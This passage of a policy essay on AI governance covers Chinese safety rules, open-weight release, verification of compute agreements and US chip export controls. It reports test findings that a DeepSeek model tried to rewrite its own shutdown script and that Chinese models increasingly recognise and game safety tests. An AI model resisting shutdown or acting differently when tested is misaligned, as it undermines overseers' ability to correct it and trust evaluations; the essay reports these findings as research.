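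Chinese officials have begun to worry about severe risks. Singer finds that the 2025 framework covered them alongside the party's usual concern with content. In February 2026 a think tank under the industry ministry added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Xi mentioned loss of control in a July speech, apparently for the first time about AI specifically. But contributors to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford discussion of the speech, warn that "control" can mean several things in Chinese policy, including political control. They also doubt that China's leaders worry, as Western researchers do, about AI pursuing the wrong goals.

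Enforcement has concentrated on content:

- In 2024 a district CAC office in Chongqing suspended an AI writing website for 15 days because it had generated prohibited material.
- In the first stage of a national campaign in 2025, the CAC took action against more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.
- In 2026 it penalised the video-editing app Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng AI, both owned by ByteDance, for breaking the labelling rules, Mills reports.

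China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) also attributes the year's increase in enforcement largely to labelling. None of these cases concerned hacking, pathogens or loss of control. A missing label is much easier to find than a weak safeguard, so this doesn't prove that the CAC would ignore a dangerous model. So far, however, Chinese developers have had far more reason to worry about their models' answers on Tiananmen Square than on nerve gas. California's law addresses catastrophic risks more directly. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish how they manage them, with penalties of up to $1 million.

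### What Chinese developers do about severe risks

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a set of voluntary safety commitments, and by the following summer 18 had disclosed how they were carrying them out, according to Bird & Bird (2025). These disclosures rarely include much detail about particular models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, looked at 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). For just nine models, the results were available by launch. That is very few, even though the count goes back to 2021 and so includes many models too weak to be dangerous, and companies may have run tests that they didn't publish.

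The most detailed policy so far is DeepSeek's, published on 3 December 2026. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it works. The company assesses each new model for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area it compares the model with the best open-weight model and the best closed one:

- **L1:** weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after ordinary safety checks.
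- **L2:** at least as capable as the best open-weight model, but behind the best closed one. It needs further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from an internal ethics committee.
- **L3:** at least as capable as the best closed model. The committee can approve publication only if tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the company's red lines.

Before publishing any model, DeepSeek sensibly tests it without the filters that run on its own servers, because people who download the model won't have those filters. The policy's weakness is that its levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80 and DeepSeek's new model scores 60, which puts it in L2. If a competitor then publishes an open-weight model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1, though it is as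 dangerous as before. A weaker model may add little danger once a stronger one is public, but if every company reasons this way, they can all release models as dangerous as the least careful company's.

The committee has at least seven members from the company's managers and staff, with outside experts invited when necessary. China's 2023 rules on research ethics also require at least seven members, so state regulation may have shaped the policy more than its voluntary form suggests. Liu doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

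Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of its hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and Moonshot AI removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both companies sell themselves on openness and performance, so they had little to gain and something to lose from these steps. This is some evidence that they take the danger seriously.

Independent tests show that Chinese models are less dangerous than the best American ones but also less well guarded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the June 2026 model with American models running without their outer layer of safeguards, to measure what each could do.

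| Model | Building attacks on Chrome's V8 engine | Hacking puzzles solved | PhD-level science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 21.4% | 39.3% | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (US) | 38.1% | 48.4% | 90.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 40.7% | 70.5% | 95.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (US) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 was about level with the American models in science but well behind in hacking. When CAISI tested its safeguards, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, such as requests for help with sabotage. But it never refused in ten tasks where CAISI asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

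The American government has an interest in making Chinese models look unsafe. However, CAISI also reported that GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight models, and British testers reached similar conclusions about Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best publicly available closed models succeeded in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

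Chinese testers also publish unflattering results. Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in a Concordia test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them. The higher figure matters more for an open-weight model because users can run it without those filters.

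All of these tests may overstate how safe the models are, because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. In June 2026, Chow reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to recognising one nearly as often as American models.

### Why governments can't recall open weights

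A government can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers. UK AISI explains that governments permanently lose this option once the weights are public. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could download a compressed, 1.4-terabyte copy of Kimi K3 in about three hours. If Beijing ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw the model the next day, the company could delete its own copy, but copies downloaded in Brazil or Russia would keep working.

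CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. Z.ai has conceded that it can't control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The same openness helps defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked the work. This benefit doesn't make a release any easier to reverse.

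China's power over its companies is therefore useful mainly before they publish a model. On paper, its strictest check may not apply then, because the generative-AI measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and a company that only uploads weights to a foreign website isn't obviously offering one. Beijing has also not intervened when it could have. Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, infers that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

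They have good reasons to like open models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. The committee wants Americans to use American models, so it has reason to emphasise the threat, but its account is compatible with Webster's. Chinese models have spread around the world because they are cheap, good and free to download.

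Beijing's attitude to open models may be changing. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying a model abroad if it contains restricted technology, but wouldn't apply to foreigners using a model that stays on the developer's servers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* doesn't expect this to end open-weight release. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models when it wants to. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thinks China may adopt tiered rules for open models, perhaps with stricter conditions for the riskier ones.

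### Can a one-party state restrain its own companies?

Optimists think a one-party state can act faster than a democracy and has its own reasons to do so. The CAC published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect four months later. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, and in July 2026 it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mills notes. China can also punish a large company severely. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York against the CAC's wishes, the regulator had its app removed from Chinese app stores. A year later it fined Didi about 8 billion yuan, hundreds of times the maximum fine under the amended Cybersecurity Law.

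The party fears losing control of AI, and it also has reason to worry about hacking. In Lawfare, writers who interviewed AI researchers in China suspect that neither the Chinese nor the American government will tolerate open models once they become powerful hacking tools. This is plausible because a stolen or misused model could be used to attack Chinese hospitals and ministries as easily as American ones.

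Sceptics reply that a regulator's speed doesn't help if it has other priorities. The first draft of the 2023 rules would have required all training data to comply with censorship. Officials dropped the requirement because it would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. If the party relaxed even its political controls to help the industry catch up, it might well relax controls on hacking or biology too. China's cabinet also included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but not 2025.

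Some local governments also have a financial reason to protect AI companies, because they own shares in them. In March 2025, investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The cities would lose money if a regulator stopped the company's best model. The national CAC can overrule local officials, but it first has to learn of the problem. Beijing failed to notice illegal CFC-11 production in eastern China, for example, until foreign scientists measured the gas.

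The sceptics' best argument is that the state doesn't restrain itself. The generative-AI measures apply to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a model that the army uses internally. The Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. Democracies make similar exceptions. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts military and national security uses. But European parliaments and newspapers can investigate what their armies do under that exemption, while in China only other members of the leadership can check the leadership.

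The third premise should therefore be split into two claims. The claim that China doesn't share the norms is weak for terrorism, accidents and loss of control, because its officials and companies increasingly describe these dangers as others do, and a few companies have made sacrifices to reduce them. The claim that China lacks checks is much stronger. China could probably make its companies obey an agreement that the party wanted to keep, perhaps more reliably than the United States could. But its domestic rules give no assurance about a secret military programme, because they weren't written to restrain one.

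### Russia and the Gulf states

Russia and the Gulf monarchies want different things from AI than China does. Russia has no company near the frontier, and sanctions make it hard to buy advanced chips. Its main AI policies have been a voluntary ethics code from 2021 and laws that let companies test new technology under relaxed rules. Its general censorship laws also apply to chatbots. Russia would lose little by accepting a cap on the largest training runs, but it uses AI in drones over Ukraine and would probably refuse limits on that. It also benefits from other countries' open models. The Russian company T-Bank built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen.

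The United Arab Emirates, an absolute monarchy with no free elections, wants to become a centre for AI. It appointed a minister for AI in 2017, has published its own open-weight Falcon models and prefers broad principles to detailed rules. Its data protection law exempts government bodies. But the country depends on American chips, which gives the United States influence that it doesn't have over China or Russia. To keep access to American technology, G42, the leading Emirati AI company, accepted an American security condition and agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

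## Whether breaches of an AI agreement could be detected and punished

China's domestic rules can't assure other governments that it has no secret AI programme, so those governments would have to check for themselves. The critics' fourth premise is that they couldn't check, or could do little about what they found.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to establish that a country's declared computing is what the country says it is, and that the country isn't hiding any more. A country that wants to cheat will do so wherever inspectors are less likely to catch it, so if they would catch 90 percent of violations in declared data centres but only 20 percent in hidden ones, the agreement's effective detection rate is 20 percent. That would deter cheating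 in the simplest game described earlier, where the threshold was 11 percent, but not in the version with a prize for winning the race, where it was 22 percent.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. It makes pessimistic assumptions, for example that algorithms improve quickly and that armies use AI for their most secret work. In November 2026, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, still found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more research and testing.

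### Chip counts and location

Advanced AI chips come from very few factories. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could therefore count chips as they leave the factory and track each one to a registered building.

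The chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips worldwide to the companies that own them. It traced another 1.12 million to China but not to particular companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. In a search limited to large sites, Epoch AI identified the buildings that house 15 percent of the total.

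Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check a chip's location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with its identity, which it authenticates with a secret key. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Kuala Lumpur takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in Beijing. The test reveals only the chip's rough location and nothing about the data on it.

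However, someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small tests. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes signal-based checks as affordable but with significant shortcomings, and recommends that inspectors follow up suspicious results. Nvidia seems to think chip tracking is practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalls Nvidia staff saying "of course we can do this", although the company's trade association had publicly called the proposed tracking "potentially infeasible".

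A closed government could keep its chips off the internet, as armies often do anyway, and outsiders would learn only that the chips had stopped responding. Outsiders would also need Beijing's permission to count the chips that Chinese factories make.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspections could begin without new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which include taking sample chips apart and watching constantly for deception, are not yet feasible.

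Counting the chips at a site can confirm that the declared chips are present, but not what they are being used for. However, it reveals only the site's size and layout, so it largely avoids the conflict between transparency and military secrecy discussed earlier.

Inspectors also need to arrive unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the American chip-tracking bill, in the version a House committee passed in March 2026, mentions only "periodic" audits, which would give operators time to move anything incriminating. Rehman has no legal training, but the point is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

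China already admits some foreign inspectors. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency works there alongside Chinese regulators that belong to party-led ministries. The essay argues that truly independent regulators are unrealistic in China but that competent and fairly transparent ones are possible. The nuclear precedent is limited, though, because China is a recognised nuclear-weapon state and chose which civilian sites to offer for inspection, while an AI agreement would have to cover sites China would rather not offer.

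### Checking declared training runs

Some American, European and Chinese rules already require developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that such reporting doesn't replace outside checks. An inspector could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer would hand over the code, data and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector would then rerun randomly chosen stretches on a computer both sides trust and see whether the results match. The inspector would also compare the total computation declared with the hours the chips ran and the electricity they used.

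Verifying which training run produced which model would show whether the model a company uses is the one that passed the required tests. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, written by a team building verification tools, recommends that governments and companies decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one.

This method could expose more than any other, since the code, data and trained model are a developer's most valuable secrets. To protect them, the trusted computer could release only a pass or fail result. Some chips also have security features designed to let an outsider test a model without seeing it. AISI has piloted these features with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes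 recording the traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the owner used those chips, but no evidence about undeclared chips.

Most of the technology for detecting breaches isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant add-on for existing chips in under two years. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

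Once re-running worked, it would suit a closed society better than interviews, because it doesn't depend on anyone speaking freely. But each side would distrust the other's hardware. China might suspect that American-designed chips contain hidden functions, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei's.

### Intelligence gathering

Intelligence agencies can already detect large data centres by satellite, without the other side's consent. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), mainly by their cooling equipment. Such a site can fit into 2,000 square metres but needs a large water-based cooling system. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with several stands out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents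 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has no noticeable cooling equipment outside.

Satellites can spot a data centre in China as easily as one in the United States, but they can't show what it is used for. Spies or intercepted messages might reveal its purpose, but spying and interception are probably harder in a closed society. A government that learned of a breach this way might have to expose its sources to convince other countries, which would be a problem if the agreement relied on many of them to impose penalties.

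### Protected reporting by staff

A secret programme needs engineers, and any of them might report it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and close to ready. But they can't say how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Suppose 500 people know about a forbidden programme and each independently has a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 39 percent. It falls to about 5 percent if fear of prison reduces each person's chance to 0.01 percent, or if each person's chance stays at 0.1 percent but only 50 people know.

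Whistleblowing works worst in a closed society. A Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a military project would risk a long prison sentence, and relatives might suffer too. A promise of asylum would help only those who could get out. The United States also needs better whistleblower protections, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Congress legislate them as part of rules on automated AI research. Governments could limit what they expose by letting staff report only breaches of the agreement, and only in private.

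### A forbidden training run

Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations without approval, and a government wants to complete one in 90 days. A chip of the H100 class can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation, over 90 days of 86,400 seconds each, it performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations

The run therefore needs about 32,000 chips. At 10 MW per 10,000 chips, they would draw about 32 MW, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes.

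If the government used a declared data centre for the forbidden run, inspectors could look for chip-hours that aren't accounted for. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours. A centre with 50,000 chips has 108 million available in 90 days, so once inspectors have confirmed that more than 39 million went to permitted work, too few are left for the run. They would have to confirm much more if the run could last a year or use several centres.

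If the government used an undeclared site and didn't disguise it, satellites would probably find it. The site would be three times as large as the smallest that satellites reliably detect. By a 2023 estimate, the world had only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, so investigators could examine every undeclared one.

Deliberate concealment makes detection much less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the site considered here falls within that range. Counting chips wouldn't reliably reveal it today, because the run needs less than 0.2 percent of the world's AI chips, while perhaps a million are unaccounted for. Detection would depend largely on spies and on staff who report the site.

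The largest training runs are much easier to detect. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that frontier development was already approaching the use of hundreds of thousands of chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ operations would need about 320,000 chips and 320 MW of power, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider even 100,000 chips difficult to hide. A breach involving a run of this size could therefore probably be detected, even in China.

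### Why chip counts become less useful

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, training a model as capable as the one in the example will take far fewer chips within a few years.

| Years later | Operations needed | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Power | Could satellites find the site if nobody hid it? |
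|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Probably |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 MW | Near the limit |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | Doubtful |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | Unlikely |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.13 MW | Almost certainly not |

An agreement would have to lower its computing limit by a factor of three every year to keep covering the same abilities. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of progress.

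Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. If they divided the original run among ten, each would draw about 3 MW, well below what satellites reliably detect. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres. They also propose limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The group could still send out text but couldn't efficiently share the updates that distributed training requires. Inspectors could check this limit without seeing any code, but only at sites they knew about.

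Limits on training also don't cover gains from running a finished model more heavily. A model can often solve harder problems with more computing time for each one, and an organisation can run thousands of copies at once. A country could keep to a cap on training and still become much more powerful by buying chips to run the models it already had. *An International Agreement* argues that governments should halt training before it produces a dangerous model, because controlling the model's use afterwards would require more invasive checks.

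Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a fixed level of ability out of reach forever. They suggest using verification to monitor the frontier, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. If an agreement only has to delay that spread by a few years, the decline in the table is much less damaging.

### What outsiders probably couldn't check

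Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. The eighteen or so H100 chips needed to hold Kimi K3 would draw about 18 kilowatts. A police force could use them in an ordinary office to search for protesters in camera footage. Outsiders would see nothing unusual, and the police might use the same chips to help investigate burglaries the next day.

Weapons are even harder to check. A drone can carry a small model, and an army could change the software after inspectors left. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. Even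 if they did, an outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

Governments faced this difficulty when they negotiated a nuclear test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recalls that the American and Soviet disagreement over a complete ban in early 1963 could be summed up by the number of inspections each country would allow a year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. That summer they gave up on a complete ban and prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, while underground tests continued for decades.

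A similar AI agreement would cover the largest training runs but not most military and police use. It could be worth having, but it would do little to help the people armies and police use AI against.

### Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence

The most ambitious proposals would ban or postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all intellectual tasks. *An International Agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a coalition and try to extend it to every country. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. At 40 percent utilisation, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

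The proposal would also ban research that makes AI more capable, since its limit would otherwise lose its effect as training became cheaper. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, which is practical, according to the proposal, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can work out a better algorithm on paper, without the space and electricity that chips need. Interviews and whistleblowing depend on people talking, so they would work worst in the country that Americans most want to check.

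According to Koopmanschap and Barten, other proposals set different limits. *Building the Pause Button* would ban training runs above 10²⁵ operations, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would ban those above 10²⁷. A 90-day run would need about 320 chips to reach the lowest proposed limit, 10²⁴, about 3,200 to reach 10²⁵ and about 320,000 to reach 10²⁷. Satellites alone might be enough to enforce the highest limit, but it would allow much more capable models than the others. The lowest would prohibit training another model like DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and has been public since January 2025.

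*An International Agreement* also considers dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. It instead recommends letting the chips keep running existing models, which is riskier but would make the treaty easier to sign.

According to the proposal, the political will doesn't exist yet, and the American government still lacks it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that at the UN in September, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The same week, American lawmakers unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. If the United States passed such a law without an agreement with China, it would bind American companies but not their main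 competitors, as critics of AI rules warn.

### What could follow a breach

Inspectors would usually find suspicious signs, such as an unexplained power line or a few thousand missing chips, rather than proof. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the chips involved, with partial penalties as a further option. Inspectors would also have to decide whether a company had acted alone. An agreement could require governments to report violations on their territory, and a government that failed to report a breach it should have noticed would then share the blame.

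The simplest response to a breach is for the other side to leave the agreement and resume its own development. It can do this without anyone's permission, so the threat is fairly believable. But, as in the earlier game, leaving hurts the country that leaves, and it doesn't remove the forbidden model, which the cheating country can copy and keep. The threat works best when inspectors can detect a training run before it finishes.

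Sanctions hurt the violator without restarting the AI race, but they work slowly. A training run can take 90 days, while sanctions may take years to change a government's behaviour, if they change it at all. China and the United States can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, so other countries would have to impose them without the Council's authority. Many of those countries depend on trade with both. Sanctions are more promising against a smaller state that breaks an agreement both powers support.

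Cutting off chips punishes a violator more precisely, because the violator needs chips to take advantage of the breach. The small number of suppliers makes this practical. However, the threat works only against a country that would otherwise get the chips. The United States already restricts advanced chips to China, so the threat would be stronger if China could buy more of them while it complied. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as caught between bargaining with China over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. Bargaining would give Washington more to take away after a breach, but it would also let China stockpile chips first. China can't punish an American breach by cutting off chips in the same way, though it could restrict rare earths, as it did in 2025.

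Some proposals would build a switch into the chips so that an authority could turn them off remotely. The switch would act much faster than a trade ban and would work on chips already delivered. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve its use. Even so, neither government is likely to run its army's computers on chips that a rival might find a way to disable.

The last option is sabotage. Fujimoto and Benz describe Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid to dominate AI. They might damage a training run with a cyberattack or, in an extreme case, attack the data centre. Like export controls, the threat doesn't require the target's consent, so it could work between governments that would never agree to inspections. Sabotage could also stop a dangerous model before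 anyone finished it, which sanctions probably couldn't.

The name invites a poor comparison with mutual assured destruction. A nuclear power retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas here a government would have to strike first, based on its judgement of what a rival's computers were doing. Because no clear line separates a bid for dominance from ordinary competition, it could end up attacking a nuclear-armed country over a commercial product. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly become targets for adversaries who want to harm their rivals. Governments may therefore also find it hard to tell enforcement from ordinary aggression.

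Sabotage may also cause only a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later had many more than before. A developer that keeps copies of a half-trained model elsewhere could resume training from the latest one. Governments that expected such attacks would also have good reason to put their data centres underground or divide them among many small sites, which would make them much harder for inspectors and satellites to find.

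## Export controls as a limit that needs no consent

Inspections work only if the other government lets inspectors in, and most penalties work only if it has something to lose. Export controls need neither, because the supplying country enforces them on its own companies. The main counter-argument to the critics is therefore that export controls can limit a government that shares no one's norms and keeps no promises, as long as other countries make something it needs and refuse to sell it. But the controls work only while suppliers are few and agree with each other, smuggling stays small, and the target can't make a good substitute.

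### From lithography machines to rented chips

A frontier model depends on a long chain of suppliers, and the United States and its allies can cut that chain at several points. The chain starts with ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for ASML's more advanced older-generation machines, and Japan has restricted 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. A factory with only the older machines can still make fairly advanced chips by printing each layer several times, but this is slow and ruins more chips.

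Chip factories, above all TSMC's in Taiwan, then turn designs into processors. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, added controls on some of this memory in December 2024. The supply chain ends at data centres, which can rent their chips to customers anywhere. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced chips or the machines to make them might still rent such chips by the hour in Malaysia.

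Most of these suppliers aren't American. US law reaches them through the "foreign direct product" rule, whose version for advanced chips appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*. Roughly, a chip made abroad falls under American export law if it is powerful enough and its maker relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. If a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip and orders it from TSMC, TSMC needs an American licence because its factories use American equipment, even though nothing crosses the American border. TSMC has good reason to apply, since Washington could cut it off from tools and customers it can't replace.

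TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, in 2020 because of an earlier rule of this kind. But CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had since made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, on orders from companies that hid that Huawei was the real customer.

Export controls therefore require the consent of other supplier countries, though not of the target. Washington spent months persuading the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrict their own equipment makers, and Congress is still unhappy with the gaps that remain. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes a Senate bill that would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers.

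### From the first controls to the H200

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains. A chip needed a licence only if it both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

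A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap. Since then the main test has been total processing performance (TPP), the trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit for most chips was 4,800. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculates too slowly to be good for training models but reads its memory faster than an H100, which makes it good for running them.

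| Chip | TPP | Compared with an H100 | Position in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 15% | US licence needed since April 2025; sales allowed again from July 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 12,000 | 76% | Domestic product |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 15,832 | 100% | Licence needed since 2022 or launch; case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 227% | Barred |

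China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the Trump administration required a licence to export them there in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, the chips had only about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. The administration lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. Its internet regulator also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained backdoors, which the company denied.

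The next concession came in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. An H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, which Washington had blocked nine months earlier. Applicants have to certify, among other things, that the exports won't delay orders for American customers (Federal Register, 2026). The presumption of denial remained for Chinese companies' operations outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a licence for its operations at home than for those abroad.

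Beijing hesitated again. That month, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told shipping agents the H200 was not permitted. In April, Epoch AI still considered the effect on legal shipments uncertain.

This record mostly reflects what the Chinese government wants, rather than weak demand among Chinese buyers for the chips that Washington permits. Chinese buyers have paid smugglers up to twice the manufacturer's price for Nvidia hardware. Beijing seems to want those buyers to use Huawei's chips, so that its own industry grows and Washington has less to withhold.

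### The November 2026 rule on remote access

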